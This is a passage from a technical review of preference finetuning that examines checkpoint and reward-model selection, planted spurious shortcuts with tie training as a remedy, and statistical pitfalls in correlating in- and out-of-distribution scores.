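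Evidence from supervised finetuning suggests that choosing checkpoints by one metric and judging them by another can cause much of the error in selection. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B learned to complete simulated household tasks over 50 epochs. Validation loss was lowest within the first few epochs and then rose steadily. Success rates could keep improving long afterwards, both on the easy tasks used for training and on harder, unfamiliar ones. Stopping at the lowest loss would therefore have been a mistake for both kinds of task. The in-distribution success rate would have been a better guide, though some runs had sudden drops late in training.

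### Keeping the last checkpoint

If the metric is the problem, developers could choose checkpoints by the quality of the model's own answers to held-out prompts. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) tested how much better this works than keeping the last checkpoint. They saved 10 to 31 checkpoints from each of 60 supervised runs on mathematics problems, used each rule to choose one checkpoint per run, and scored the chosen checkpoints on separate test questions.

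The checkpoint with the lowest validation loss was 0.70 points less accurate than the last one (95% interval −1.37 to −0.09). Choosing by the accuracy of generated answers instead gained only 0.01 points over the last checkpoint (−0.33 to +0.35). Twelve new runs on common-sense questions gave a similar result, with a change of −0.96 points when choosing by validation loss and +0.09 when choosing by answer accuracy.

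Better checkpoints existed, since the best and worst checkpoints of a run typically differed by 3.5 points in the wider set of 75 runs. A few hundred validation questions were too few to find the best one reliably, because a checkpoint can lead on a small sample by luck.

Keeping the last checkpoint is less safe in preference finetuning, because win rate can fall well before the end of a run. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, warn that validation loss does not reliably show when to stop such a run. A developer training with DPO may therefore need to score generated answers to detect a decline, even if those scores cannot show which of two good checkpoints is better.

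### Stopping weak candidates early

Partly trained models' scores on the target benchmarks were more useful for choosing a configuration than their validation loss. Mahadik and colleagues ranked the configurations after 600 steps, about 30% of a run, by their average score over all eleven benchmarks. The correlation between this ranking and the final one was between 0.85 and 0.90 for the three smaller models, 0.76 at 8 billion parameters and 0.63 at 14 billion. At 4 billion parameters, the configuration leading after 600 steps was also the best at the end.

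Reusing settings from another experiment was much riskier. The best shared configuration at 1.7 billion parameters was almost the worst at 4 billion. Changing the preference data could be just as harmful: the best settings for the original dataset had a regret of 1.00 on UltraFeedback at both 8 and 14 billion parameters, even though the starting models and benchmarks were the same. UltraFeedback runs were less than a quarter as long, which may be why higher learning rates worked better for them.

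A fixed cutoff is also risky. On UltraFeedback, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's chat ranking after 20% of the run had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, but after 30% the correlation was 0.72. Mahadik and colleagues therefore recommend using early scores to narrow the choices, without applying the same cutoff to every run.

These correlations compare the same benchmarks at two points in training, so they are not direct evidence about in-distribution scores. They do limit how much later training can have changed the ranking of configurations, because early rankings would have been poor predictors if out-of-distribution quality had collapsed late in some runs and kept rising in others. The correlations would not reveal a decline that affected all configurations about equally, since the ranking would stay the same.

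### Some methods forgive a bad choice

A poor selection rule does more harm when results worsen quickly away from the best settings. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared how quickly this happens for three methods. They trained Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety and helpfulness, then tested it on prompts from a different dataset, HH-RLHF, and scored the responses with a public reward model.

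Besides DPO, they tested two methods that correct for answer length. LN-DPO, which they introduced, divides each of DPO's log probability ratios by the number of tokens in the answer. SimPO also divides by length, but it uses the model's own log probabilities without comparing them to the starting model's, and it requires the preferred answer to lead by a set margin.

At their best settings the methods were nearly equal, with DPO's answers winning 47.5% of direct comparisons with SimPO's. Ahrabian and colleagues also compared the models at the 75th percentile of each method's results, to represent a developer who searches settings less thoroughly, and DPO's win rate fell to 44.3%. Lower values of $\beta$ gave DPO its best results but also made its scores vary more, and many DPO runs failed to improve on the starting model.

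This study reports no in-distribution scores, so it cannot show whether choosing by them would have found the good settings. Ahrabian and colleagues identified the best settings from the HH-RLHF test results, and even chose the supervised starting model that way. Picking the highest of many scores on one test set also tends to overstate how well the winner would do on new prompts. The results are still useful to a developer who has only a weak signal for choosing settings, and who should therefore care more about a method's typical result than its peak. By that standard, SimPO and LN-DPO came out ahead in this experiment, though it covered only one model and one pair of datasets.

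### Choosing a reward model by its benchmark score

With RLHF, developers must also choose a reward model, and they usually go by its accuracy on a public benchmark. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such benchmark, with 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%.

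They checked the benchmark against two uses of a reward model. For best-of-16 sampling, they used each of 113 reward models to select one of 16 answers that a single language model gave to each test question. The reward models' average benchmark scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the selected answers.

The same language model was also trained with PPO, using 17 of the reward models. Before this training it averaged 54.1 on nine tests, and a DPO model averaged 60.3. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave poor results, so the benchmark was useful for ruling them out. But reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 on the benchmark all led to similarly good models, about level with the DPO model. Within that range, choosing the top reward model was little better than choosing a middling one.

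Some high-scoring reward models did badly because they did not match the rest of the training setup. Results dropped when the reward model had been trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. They dropped even more when the reward model and the language model came from different lines of finetuning, even if they shared a base model. Weakening the KL penalty did not eliminate the drop. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a good reward model's training recipe to their own model and data instead of downloading the highest-scoring reward model.

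The contrast between best-of-16 sampling and PPO fits the idea that in-distribution scores are most reliable near the starting model. Best-of-16 sampling has a KL distance of only about 1.8 by Gao and colleagues' formula, and PPO can go much further. But distance is only one possible explanation. The two comparisons also used different numbers of reward models and different tests, and the PPO results came from the best checkpoint over several settings, which would help to reduce the differences among them.

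Other studies show that how well a reward model's score predicts the quality of the finished model depends on the benchmark. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people compare models trained with different reward models. Among the leading reward models, a higher score on the original RewardBench was associated with a worse finished model. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained a language model with 17 reward models. Scores on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while scores on CARE, the paper's own benchmark of cultural knowledge, explained more than 60%.

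A narrow range of scores can by itself produce a weak correlation. In *R-Align* (2026), reward models that explain their judgments had accuracies between 73 and 76% on one benchmark, and accuracy correlated at only 0.37 with the performance of the finished models. A score that also counted the quality of the explanations correlated at 0.95.

Accuracy also counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, although some errors do no harm in training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights errors by the harm they would do in reinforcement learning. The weighted scores usually predicted the finished model's performance better than plain accuracy, but the correlation was still weak in some cases.

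### Validating on withheld domains

One remedy is to validate on data from sources left out of training. A team with preference data from five forums could train on four, validate on the fifth, and repeat this with each forum in turn. It would then choose the settings that did best on the held-out forums. Two recent papers test similar ideas, though neither studies preference finetuning.

Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, studied image classifiers, with 64 configurations for each task. The standard rule chose the configuration with the best accuracy on held-out images from the familiar domains. The alternative rule worked in three steps:

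1. Keep the 16 configurations with the best accuracy on familiar domains.
2. Retrain each one several times, leaving out a different domain each time, and measure its accuracy on the missing domain.
3. Choose the configuration with the highest average accuracy minus the standard deviation across domains.

Under this rule, a configuration that scores 80% on each of three withheld domains would get 80 points. One that scores 90%, 84% and 72% has a higher average, 82%, but would get only 74.5 points because the rule subtracts the standard deviation of 7.5.

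Zaveri designed the rule on two collections of images and fixed it before testing it on two others, which contained 14 new domains. On average it was 0.097 percentage points better than the standard rule, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It did better on five domains and worse on nine, with differences ranging from +2.7 to −4.3 points. An earlier rule, based on the average and lowest accuracy across withheld domains, made no clear difference on images and lowered accuracy by about 0.3 points on product reviews.

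The likely weakness is that familiar domains may not differ from each other in the same way they differ from a new one. Settings that work well when a model moves from one forum to another may not work well when it moves to medical questions. The interval is wide enough to include a useful gain, so the result does not rule out that withholding domains can help in general. But the method takes a lot of compute, because every candidate needs an extra training run for each domain left out, and preference finetuning takes far more compute per run than training these small classifiers.

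Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, looked for a signal that needs no validation data. They trained 48 configurations of small neural networks on each of several biological prediction tasks. Ordinary validation ranked the models fairly well for new data on the molecular tasks, with correlations of 0.44 to 0.77. The correlation was close to zero on two protein tasks and 0.19 for predicting responses to new drugs.

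In one of the protein tasks, every protein in the new data was fitter than any in the training data. The models that did best on the new data were four times as wide as those chosen by validation and were trained with a learning rate about twice as high. More validation data of the same kind would not have revealed this, because none of it came from the new data's fitness range.

Nagarsekar and colleagues then tried a measure based on the size of each network's activations. On most tasks it correlated with the generalisation gap, here the loss on new data minus the loss on training data. But it did not reliably find the best model, and combining it with validation made the choice worse on the protein task just described.

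A model can have a smaller gap than another and still have a higher loss on new data. For example, a model with a training loss of 0.6 and a gap of 0.1 has a loss of 0.7, while one with a training loss of 0.2 and a gap of 0.3 has a loss of 0.5. On the other protein task, the measure even favored networks that gave nearly the same prediction for every protein.

A developer who chose a checkpoint by KL distance alone could make the same mistake, because the starting model has the smallest distance.

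## Experiments that control the shift or plant a shortcut

Most of the shifts discussed so far came from existing datasets, such as the change from Reddit posts to news articles. These datasets differ in many ways at once, so researchers can rarely tell which difference caused a score to fall. A few researchers have created the shift themselves. They pick a feature unrelated to quality, make it correlate with the preferred answer in training, and remove or reverse that correlation in the test. If the rest of the test stays the same and the score falls, the model must have relied on the feature.

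### Choosing hotels by street number

In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) used a made-up task in which a model reads about a traveller and two hotels and has to choose the better one. A hotel's true quality depends on its price, its distance from the destination, its star rating and the amenities that suit the traveller. Its description also gives seven details that don't affect quality: street number, floor number, building age, year of renovation, chain tier, lobby size and number of employees.

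In the training data, these seven details correlate almost perfectly with quality, so the better hotel nearly always has, for instance, the larger lobby. The better hotel is always labeled as better. Moya and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, with DPO on 5,000 such pairs and tested it on three sets of 2,000 new pairs.

- In-distribution, with the link between details and quality intact, it chose the better hotel 92.3% of the time.
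- Out-of-distribution, it was right 74.0% of the time when they removed the link, and 64.2% when they reversed it so that better hotels had worse details.

All three tests use the same metric and labelling rule, which avoids the changes of judge and metric that complicate comparisons of DPO checkpoints. In the reversed test, the model scored above the 50% expected from guessing, so it still made some use of real quality.

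The published results don't include the starting model's accuracy. Llama may have associated premium chains and recent renovations with good hotels before finetuning, in which case DPO strengthened an existing association. It is less likely to have associated street numbers with hotel quality.

### Why correct labels may not be enough

Moya and colleagues also proved a theorem about when DPO leads to this kind of reliance. It assumes a log-linear model, in which the log-probability of an answer is a weighted sum of fixed features (up to a constant for each prompt). Causal features determine quality, and the rest are shortcuts, which never change which answer people prefer when they alone are changed. The theorem also assumes that the model's reward margins stay small enough for a straight line to approximate the logistic curve in the DPO loss.

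Let $\Delta\phi$ be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. Let $\mu$ be its average, and let $\Sigma$ be the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$, a table of how strongly the differences vary and how they vary together. If no feature is an exact combination of the others, DPO with unlimited data changes the weights by

$$\tilde\theta=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu.$$

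The shortcut weights in $\tilde\theta$ are almost always nonzero if preferred answers have more of the shortcut on average, or if the shortcut is correlated with a causal feature. More data improves the estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ but doesn't change their true values, so the reliance on the shortcut remains.

An important exception to "almost always" arises when raters follow the Bradley–Terry model and respond only to causal features, so that the true weights $\theta^\dagger$ are zero for every shortcut. When margins are small, a rater's choice is nearly even, with a slight tilt proportional to the true difference in quality. Averaging over pairs then gives $\mu=\tfrac{\beta}{2}\Sigma\theta^\dagger$, and substituting this into the formula gives $\tilde\theta=\theta^\dagger$. The effects of the shortcuts cancel exactly, so unlimited data does remove the reliance on them.

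DPO is derived from the Bradley–Terry model, so this exception is the standard case in theory. Reliance on the shortcut can persist when raters follow some other rule, or when the model cannot estimate quality accurately and the shortcut supplies the missing information. The second situation seems common in practice, since lobby size is easier to compare than the combined value of price, distance and amenities.

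An experiment with a small neural network fits that description. The network's accuracy on pairs with reversed shortcuts stayed near 25%, well below chance, as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs. The strongest shortcut was a much less noisy signal of quality than the causal features (noise level 0.15 versus 1.0), so relying on it made good use of the training data. Moya and colleagues did not vary the number of ordinary pairs for the language model, so the evidence that adding more of them doesn't help comes from theory and smaller models.

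### Training on pairs that are equally good

Their remedy, tie training, adds pairs of responses that are about equal in quality but differ in their shortcuts. It picks the preferred response in each pair by coin flip and leaves the DPO loss unchanged.

Suppose the model's implicit reward is higher for one member of a tie by a margin $m$. Averaged over the two possible labels, the loss is

$$\tfrac12\left[\log(1+e^{-m})+\log(1+e^{m})\right].$$

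This is 0.693 when $m=0$ and 1.127 when $m=2$, so training pushes the margin towards zero. Because the two hotels hardly differ in quality, the main way to shrink the margin is to rely less on the shortcuts. The random labels cancel out on average, so the model doesn't learn to dislike large lobbies either.

In the log-linear model, and under a further stability condition, one can calculate how much reliance remains. Let $p$ be the share of ties in the training data, and let $k$ be the variance of the shortcut differences in ties divided by their variance in ordinary pairs. If the shortcuts vary equally and independently, the size of the shortcut weights falls to at most

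$$\frac{1-p}{1-p+kp}$$

of its former value. With $k=5$, this is 64% for a tenth of ties and 32% for three tenths.

The table shows the hotel results with 30% ties. In "high-contrast" ties, one hotel has the best possible details and the other the worst. In "low-contrast" ties, the details follow quality as usual, so they hardly differ. The mixtures contain 25% or 10% high-contrast ties.

| Training data | In-distribution | Link removed | Link reversed |
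|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 92.3% | 74.0% | 64.2% |
| With high-contrast ties | 92.4% | 82.9% | 86.7% |
| With 25% mixture | 89.4% | 83.4% | 83.2% |
| With 10% mixture | 90.8% | 84.1% | 81.7% |
| With low-contrast ties | 91.2% | 81.9% | 76.9% |

The top two rows have the same in-distribution accuracy but are more than 22 points apart when the link is reversed. The 25% mixture has the lowest in-distribution score, yet it beats ordinary DPO by 9 and 19 points on the two shifted tests. Across the five recipes, the Spearman correlation with the in-distribution score, calculated for this reference, is −0.6 for the test with the link removed and 0 for the reversed test. Five recipes are too few to estimate a correlation, but they show that models with equal in-distribution scores can rely on a shortcut to very different degrees.

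High contrast matters mainly in the reversed test. When the link is removed, all four kinds of tie give similar results, so most of the gain in that test may come from something simpler, such as random labels discouraging overconfidence. In the reversed test, high-contrast and low-contrast ties differ by ten points. The extra training data cannot explain this difference, because both training sets had the same number of pairs added.

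The model trained on high-contrast ties does better with the link reversed than with it removed. This may be because reversed details differ in proportion to quality, so they seldom outweigh the quality difference if the model gives them only a little weight. Random details can differ greatly between two hotels of nearly equal quality, so even a small weight on them can tip the choice.

A small share of ties gave much of the benefit. In a separate series of runs, accuracy on the reversed test rose from 64.1% with no ties to 75.5% when a tenth of the pairs were ties and 86.4% when half were.

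In *Selective Tie Learning*, a follow-up from October 2026, Moya, Matlia and colleagues studied which ties to use. They point out that a tie has no effect if the model already gives both answers the same reward. They therefore trained a model on ordinary pairs, measured its reward margin on each candidate tie, and kept the ties with the largest margins. On a version of the hotel task, 500 ties chosen this way gave 92.1% accuracy with reversed shortcuts, compared with 74.6% for 500 random ones.

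They also planted a shortcut in real text, using pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF in which one answer was safer. They treated the safer answer as preferred and inserted emojis so that it usually had more of them than the other answer in training and fewer in the test. With 500 ties, accuracy was 68.4% when the ties were selected and 59.3% when they were random.

### Shortcuts that do little harm

In the hotel task, the model can pick only one hotel, so it must choose between the shortcut and true quality. When a model writes its own answer, it can often follow a shortcut and still be right. Results in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) suggest that this difference matters a lot.

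Shuieh and colleagues applied supervised finetuning, DPO and KTO to Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters. They used nine training sets covering three types of task: school mathematics, questions about a document, and instructions with constraints such as a word limit. In some sets, the preferred answers contained an irrelevant word or date that the rejected ones lacked. In others, the preferred answers came from an unusually narrow range. Each set had a version with 10% spurious data and one with 90%, which makes 162 finetuned models. They tested these models on a wider range of data than the training sets covered.

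| Task | From 10% to 90% spurious data | Methods compared |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Little change, and sometimes a slight rise | DPO and KTO ahead of supervised finetuning |
| Document questions | Large drop when every preferred answer was "no answer", smaller changes otherwise | Supervised finetuning ahead on most sets, about 40–48% against 30–34% |
| Constrained instructions | Drop in most cases when answers could use only three words; very low scores throughout on the other two sets | No clear winner |

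The two extremes make sense because a model that learns to give "no answer" can no longer answer questions, while one that learns to include the word "the" can still do arithmetic.

Accuracy fell only modestly for DPO and KTO, and in some cases rose for supervised finetuning, after training on one of the mathematics sets, in which every correct answer lay between 1 and 5. An example from the training data shows how Shuieh and colleagues kept the answers in that range: they added an instruction to divide the result by 20. The correct answer still required correct arithmetic, so the model could fit the training data without learning to guess small numbers.

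A model whose accuracy doesn't fall isn't necessarily robust. On two of the instruction sets, accuracy was already so low with 10% spurious data that it had little room to fall. The study also has no training set without spurious data, so the comparison can't show any harm from the first 10%. Each combination of settings has only one model, so small rises and falls could be noise.

The choice of measure also affects which method looks more robust. Supervised finetuning usually had the higher accuracy on document questions, but Shuieh and colleagues report that its accuracy also dropped more sharply. A developer who expects heavily contaminated data should care about accuracy at that level of contamination, which can be higher for a method that lost more points.

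### Moving the standard of judgment

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, controlled the size of a preference shift directly. Their experiment worked as follows:

1. They trained a classifier, based on the small language model GPT-2, to score how strongly a text expresses each of five emotions.
2. Another GPT-2 model, finetuned on the same kind of text, wrote two continuations of each prompt.
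3. They drew a preference between the continuations from the Bradley–Terry model, using a reward that gave fear a weight of 0.9 and anger a weight of 0.1.
4. After preference finetuning, they scored the models' texts under rewards that gave anger more and more weight.

DPO did best when the test reward was close to the training reward, and its score fell substantially as the standard moved towards anger.

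The shape of this decline follows partly from arithmetic. Let $F$ and $A$ be the average fear and anger scores of a model's texts, and $w$ the weight on anger in the test. When the reward is a weighted average, the model's score is

$$(1-w)F+wA=F-w(F-A).$$

For a fixed set of texts this is a straight line, so each further step in the standard lowers the score by the same amount. The line is steeper the more the model has specialised in fear. The made-up scores below compare a specialised model ($F=0.8$, $A=0.1$) with a more balanced one ($F=0.6$, $A=0.4$).

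| Weight on anger | Specialised model | Balanced model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (as in training) | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.7 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Choosing by in-distribution score gives the right model when the weight is below 0.4 and the wrong one when it is above. Whether in-distribution and out-of-distribution scores correlate positively or negatively across models can therefore depend entirely on how far the standard has moved. Xu and colleagues also tried a reward that multiplies the two emotion scores instead of adding them. The line need not be straight in that case, but DPO declined there too.

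### Training for the worst case

Xu and colleagues compared DPO with two variants based on distributionally robust optimisation, which minimises the loss on the worst data distribution within a set distance of the training data, rather than the average loss on the training data itself. Solving this exactly is impractical for a language model, so both variants approximate it. KLDPO weights each pair in proportion to $e^{(\ell-\bar\ell)/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is the pair's loss, $\bar\ell$ is the average loss, and a smaller $\tau$ gives high-loss pairs more weight. With $\tau=0.1$, a pair whose loss is 0.1 above average gets about 2.7 times the weight of a pair with average loss. WDPO adds a penalty when small changes to the input would change the loss a lot.

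In the emotion experiment, both robust variants kept a fairly stable score over the whole range and did better than DPO under the shift. By the formula above, a level line means that a model's texts express the two emotions about equally. A model that had barely changed from its starting point might also have a fairly level line. All the models trained for 40 epochs, which gave DPO plenty of time to specialise. Comparing the methods at the same KL distance would show whether the robust variants do more than slow the model's movement away from its starting point.

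The same doubt applies to a larger test, in which Xu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B on preferences that combined two qualities, such as truthfulness and complexity. They scored it on five measures, three of which were not used in training. Both robust variants beat DPO on all five, including the measures used in training, so some of their advantage may come from better training in general rather than from robustness to a new standard.

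Results for Llama-3.1-8B on standard benchmarks were mixed. KLDPO scored higher than DPO on hard mathematics problems (24% to 3%) and on following instructions (72% to 62%), but lower on a test of multistep reasoning (34% to 44%). These benchmarks change the task more than the standard of judgment. Without the starting model's scores, it is also unclear whether KLDPO improved the model or only degraded it less than DPO did.

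This part of the study also includes scores for the 1-billion-parameter model after two, four and six epochs of DPO. Between the second and sixth epochs, two of six benchmark scores did not change and the other four fell by one or two points. Longer training therefore did not improve out-of-distribution scores.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

In real preference data, shortcuts are harder to separate from quality. For example, longer answers are sometimes better because they contain more information, so a developer cannot simply remove the link between length and preference. With tie training, the developer does not have to identify every shortcut, but does need pairs of equally good answers.

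A reader commenting on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post by Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), objected that developers can observe only how good an answer looks. A careful review might correlate closely with true quality and still make some of the same mistakes as a quick one. Ties chosen by careful review would discourage features that fool only the quick review. The respondent agreed that tie training cannot go beyond the best available measure of quality, and the reader still wanted a realistic test before drawing conclusions.

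The tie experiments used models with 1 billion parameters, which may depend on easy cues more than larger models do. Shuieh and colleagues included models with up to 70 billion parameters but found only inconclusive evidence that size helps. The hotel and emoji tasks also measure choices between given options, so they don't show whether the model would start writing emojis itself.

The planted-shortcut experiments show that preference finetuning can produce high in-distribution scores and poor out-of-distribution ones, but they don't show that the two scores separate late in training. The theory suggests that the model starts learning shortcuts early, because the first DPO update moves the weights in proportion to $\mu$, and so towards any shortcut that is more common in preferred answers. In one simulation where labels depended only on causal features, the shortcut weights rose early, overshot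 and then drifted down, so longer training reduced reliance on the shortcuts.

The hotel results come from finished models. Scoring the same model on all three hotel tests every hundred training steps would show whether its accuracy with the link reversed rises at first and then falls, or lags from the beginning.

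## Whether the pattern could be a statistical artefact

The correlation between two scores can weaken late in training even if the model's true quality on the two kinds of data stays perfectly correlated, because measured scores always contain some error, and that error matters more once checkpoints are nearly equal in quality. The correlation can also change because both scores share a trend, several runs are pooled, win rates have an upper limit, or the judge has particular preferences.

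### Noise matters more when checkpoints are alike

Evan Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats test prompts as a random sample from a much larger population. A win rate of $p$ on $n$ prompts then has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Chen and colleagues used 500 prompts, so a win rate of 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 percentage points, or a noise variance of 5 squared percentage points.

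This does more harm when the checkpoints' true scores differ less. Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from true differences. Suppose the true win rates of early checkpoints have a standard deviation of 6.7 points, a variance of 45. If noise adds a variance of 5, their reliability is 45/50, or 0.9. If progress slows and the standard deviation shrinks to 1.8 points late in training, the true variance is only 3.2 and the reliability drops to 3.2/8.2, or 0.4.

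Charles Spearman worked out in 1904 what this does to a correlation. As Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde (2020), in *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error*, explain, random error pulls it towards zero:

$$r_{\mathrm{measured}}=r_{\mathrm{true}}\sqrt{R_{\mathrm{iid}}\,R_{\mathrm{ood}}},$$

where $R_{\mathrm{iid}}$ and $R_{\mathrm{ood}}$ are the reliabilities of the two scores. The formula assumes that the errors are independent of each other and of the true scores. If both scores behave as in the example, a perfect true correlation appears as 0.9 early and 0.4 late. A researcher would see a correlation that fades with distance from the starting model, although the relation between the scores never changed.

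Data from *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* show how much the spread of scores can affect the correlation. The paper gives win rates for eleven finished versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same judge for 1,024 in-distribution prompts from LMSYS and 805 out-of-distribution prompts from AlpacaEval. By this reference's calculation, the Pearson correlation is 0.95 across all eleven models but −0.71 among four whose LMSYS win rates lie within 2.5 percentage points of one another. Four models can give almost any correlation by chance, especially when the 95% intervals reach two percentage points either way.

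Restoring a reliability of 0.9 in the late example would take about 6,900 prompts. Using the same prompts for every checkpoint also improves reliability, without adding prompts. Some prompts are easy or hard for all checkpoints, and this part of the error shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect the correlation. If the prompt-by-prompt results of any two checkpoints correlate at 0.5, half of the noise variance cancels and the late reliability is 0.56 instead of 0.4. Miller recommends such paired comparisons for two models, and *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends them to any number. The estimate of 0.4 is therefore too low for a study that reuses its prompts.

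Much of the remaining noise comes from sampling only one answer per prompt, and averaging over several answers reduces it. Miller calculates that, in a simple case where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts, sampling four answers per prompt instead of one halves the total noise variance.

Like MT-Bench, win rate is a noisy metric, and it can be less sensitive than average reward because it reduces each comparison to a win or a loss. When *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* compared training on synthetic prompts with training on LMSYS prompts, the AlpacaEval win rates had overlapping intervals (73.3% ± 1.1 and 71.6% ± 2.0), but the average rewards did not (5.635 ± 0.015 and 5.600 ± 0.006).

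Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, studied the same problem in pretraining. They divided the spread of scores between models by the noise, measured as the variation among one model's last checkpoints. Across benchmarks, this ratio correlated at 0.79 with how often small models ranked training datasets in the same order as large ones. Neither the spread nor the noise predicted this agreement well alone. Averaging neighbouring checkpoints reduced the noise, but in preference finetuning it could also blur a peak that lasts only a few hundred steps.

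### How noisy preference finetuning is

Published estimates of noise differ widely. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) repeated its DPO runs with three training seeds and found standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of SimPO models had a standard deviation of 1.4 points over three seeds. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) kept its DPO models fixed and varied only the random sampling of answers. The standard deviations were 4.0 and 5.7 points for two model sizes on one mathematics benchmark, but below 1 point on two others.

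The usual error bars can be too narrow because they leave out differences between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), these differences were about twice as large as the sampling error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

Unlike noise in the test, noise from the training seed need not weaken the correlation between the two scores, because a lucky seed produces a model that really is better, perhaps on both test sets. But the seed can change when a run peaks, so a study with one seed can't show whether another run would peak at the same KL distance.

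### Scores that rise together

Many scores improve at once early in preference finetuning, and two rising scores will correlate even if they share only the upward trend. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), which followed one model through pretraining, found three Portuguese benchmarks whose scores had rank correlations above 0.8 with the training step. Two scores that each correlate at 0.8 with the step, and are otherwise unrelated, correlate with each other at 0.64. That correlation disappears once both scores level off, which would look as if a link between them had broken even though none existed.

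Made-up scores for five checkpoints show how strong the effect can be:

| Checkpoint | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution score | 50 | 56 | 60 | 66 | 70 |
| Out-of-distribution score | 40 | 42 | 47 | 49 | 54 |

The scores correlate at 0.98, but their changes have a correlation of −1. The in-distribution score rises by 6, 4, 6 and 4 points while the out-of-distribution score rises by 2, 5, 2 and 5, so whenever one gains more than its average, the other gains less.

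Correlating the changes between checkpoints, instead of the scores themselves, removes a steady trend but adds noise. If the errors at two checkpoints are independent, the change between them has twice the noise variance of a single score. Widely spaced checkpoints work better because the true change has had time to grow. Boglioni and colleagues used partial correlation for a similar problem when comparing several out-of-distribution tests.

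Successive checkpoints are also not independent, since each one is a small modification of the last. If every score in both series correlates at 0.8 with the score before it, a standard approximation gives 20 checkpoints an effective sample size of about four. A confidence interval calculated as if all 20 were independent will be far too narrow.

### Runs that fan out

Pooling runs can create a correlation that doesn't exist within any of them. Suppose three runs with different settings start from the same model. At first, their scores differ only by random noise of about one point, which is unrelated between the two test sets. Later the runs settle around in-distribution scores of 56, 62 and 68 and out-of-distribution scores of 54, 60 and 66, with the same noise. The pooled correlation rises from about 0 to 0.96, even though the correlation within each run stays at zero.

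A pooled covariance is the sum of the average covariance within runs and the covariance between the runs' averages. The second part grows as the runs move apart. Pooling can therefore hide that a correlation is fading within runs, or make one appear to strengthen with distance. The weak positive correlation among IPO models of different sizes in the Reddit experiments was an example of this pooling effect.

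Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, found a similar effect when pooling test questions. They compared five finetuned versions of one Qwen model on two benchmarks. The typical correlation between two versions was 0.90 when all the questions were pooled, but 0.46 when the two benchmark scores were averaged. The smaller benchmark had under 9% of the questions but contributed 91% of the noise in that average. The difference could also go the other way. When they treated whole subjects instead of single questions as the random sample for the larger benchmark, the correlation for the average rose from 0.46 to 0.92.

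Studies of preference finetuning often average several out-of-distribution benchmarks, so the same thing can happen there. If individual prompts are equally noisy in both tests, a 100-prompt test contributes about 91% of the noise variance in an equal-weight average with a 1,000-prompt test.

### Ceilings and biased judges

A win rate cannot exceed 100%, so equal improvements look smaller as it approaches that limit. On the probit scale, which Miller and colleagues used to make the relation between accuracies linear, an increase of 0.5 raises a win rate from 50% to 69%, but the same increase later raises it only from 93% to 98%. Noise also shrinks near the limit, but more slowly. With 500 prompts, the first increase is almost nine standard errors and the second is just under five.

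If only the in-distribution score is near its ceiling, it will stop changing while the out-of-distribution score continues to change, and the correlation will weaken. Rescaling the scores makes equal improvements appear as equal changes again, but it cannot recover the precision lost near the ceiling. Comparing the model with stronger answers can recover that precision, because it brings the win rate back towards 50%.

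A biased judge usually has the opposite effect. If the judge favours long answers on both test sets, both scores rise as answers get longer, whether or not the answers improve. This is an error that the two scores share, so the simple attenuation formula no longer applies. Saccenti and colleagues give a more general one. When both scores have equal true variance and equal noise, it is

$$r_{\mathrm{measured}}=\frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}+s}{1+u+s},$$

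where $s$ is the variance of the shared error and $u$ that of the independent error, each divided by the true variance. With a true correlation of −0.3 and both ratios at 0.5, the measured correlation is +0.1. A shared preference for length could therefore hide a real reversal. It could also produce a false break, if answers stop getting longer partway through training and the shared error stops varying.

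*On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) reports both ordinary and length-controlled win rates. The length-controlled rates are meant to correct for judges' bias toward longer responses. Judges may have other preferences that affect scores on both test sets, such as a liking for lists or a confident tone, and correcting for length does not remove those.

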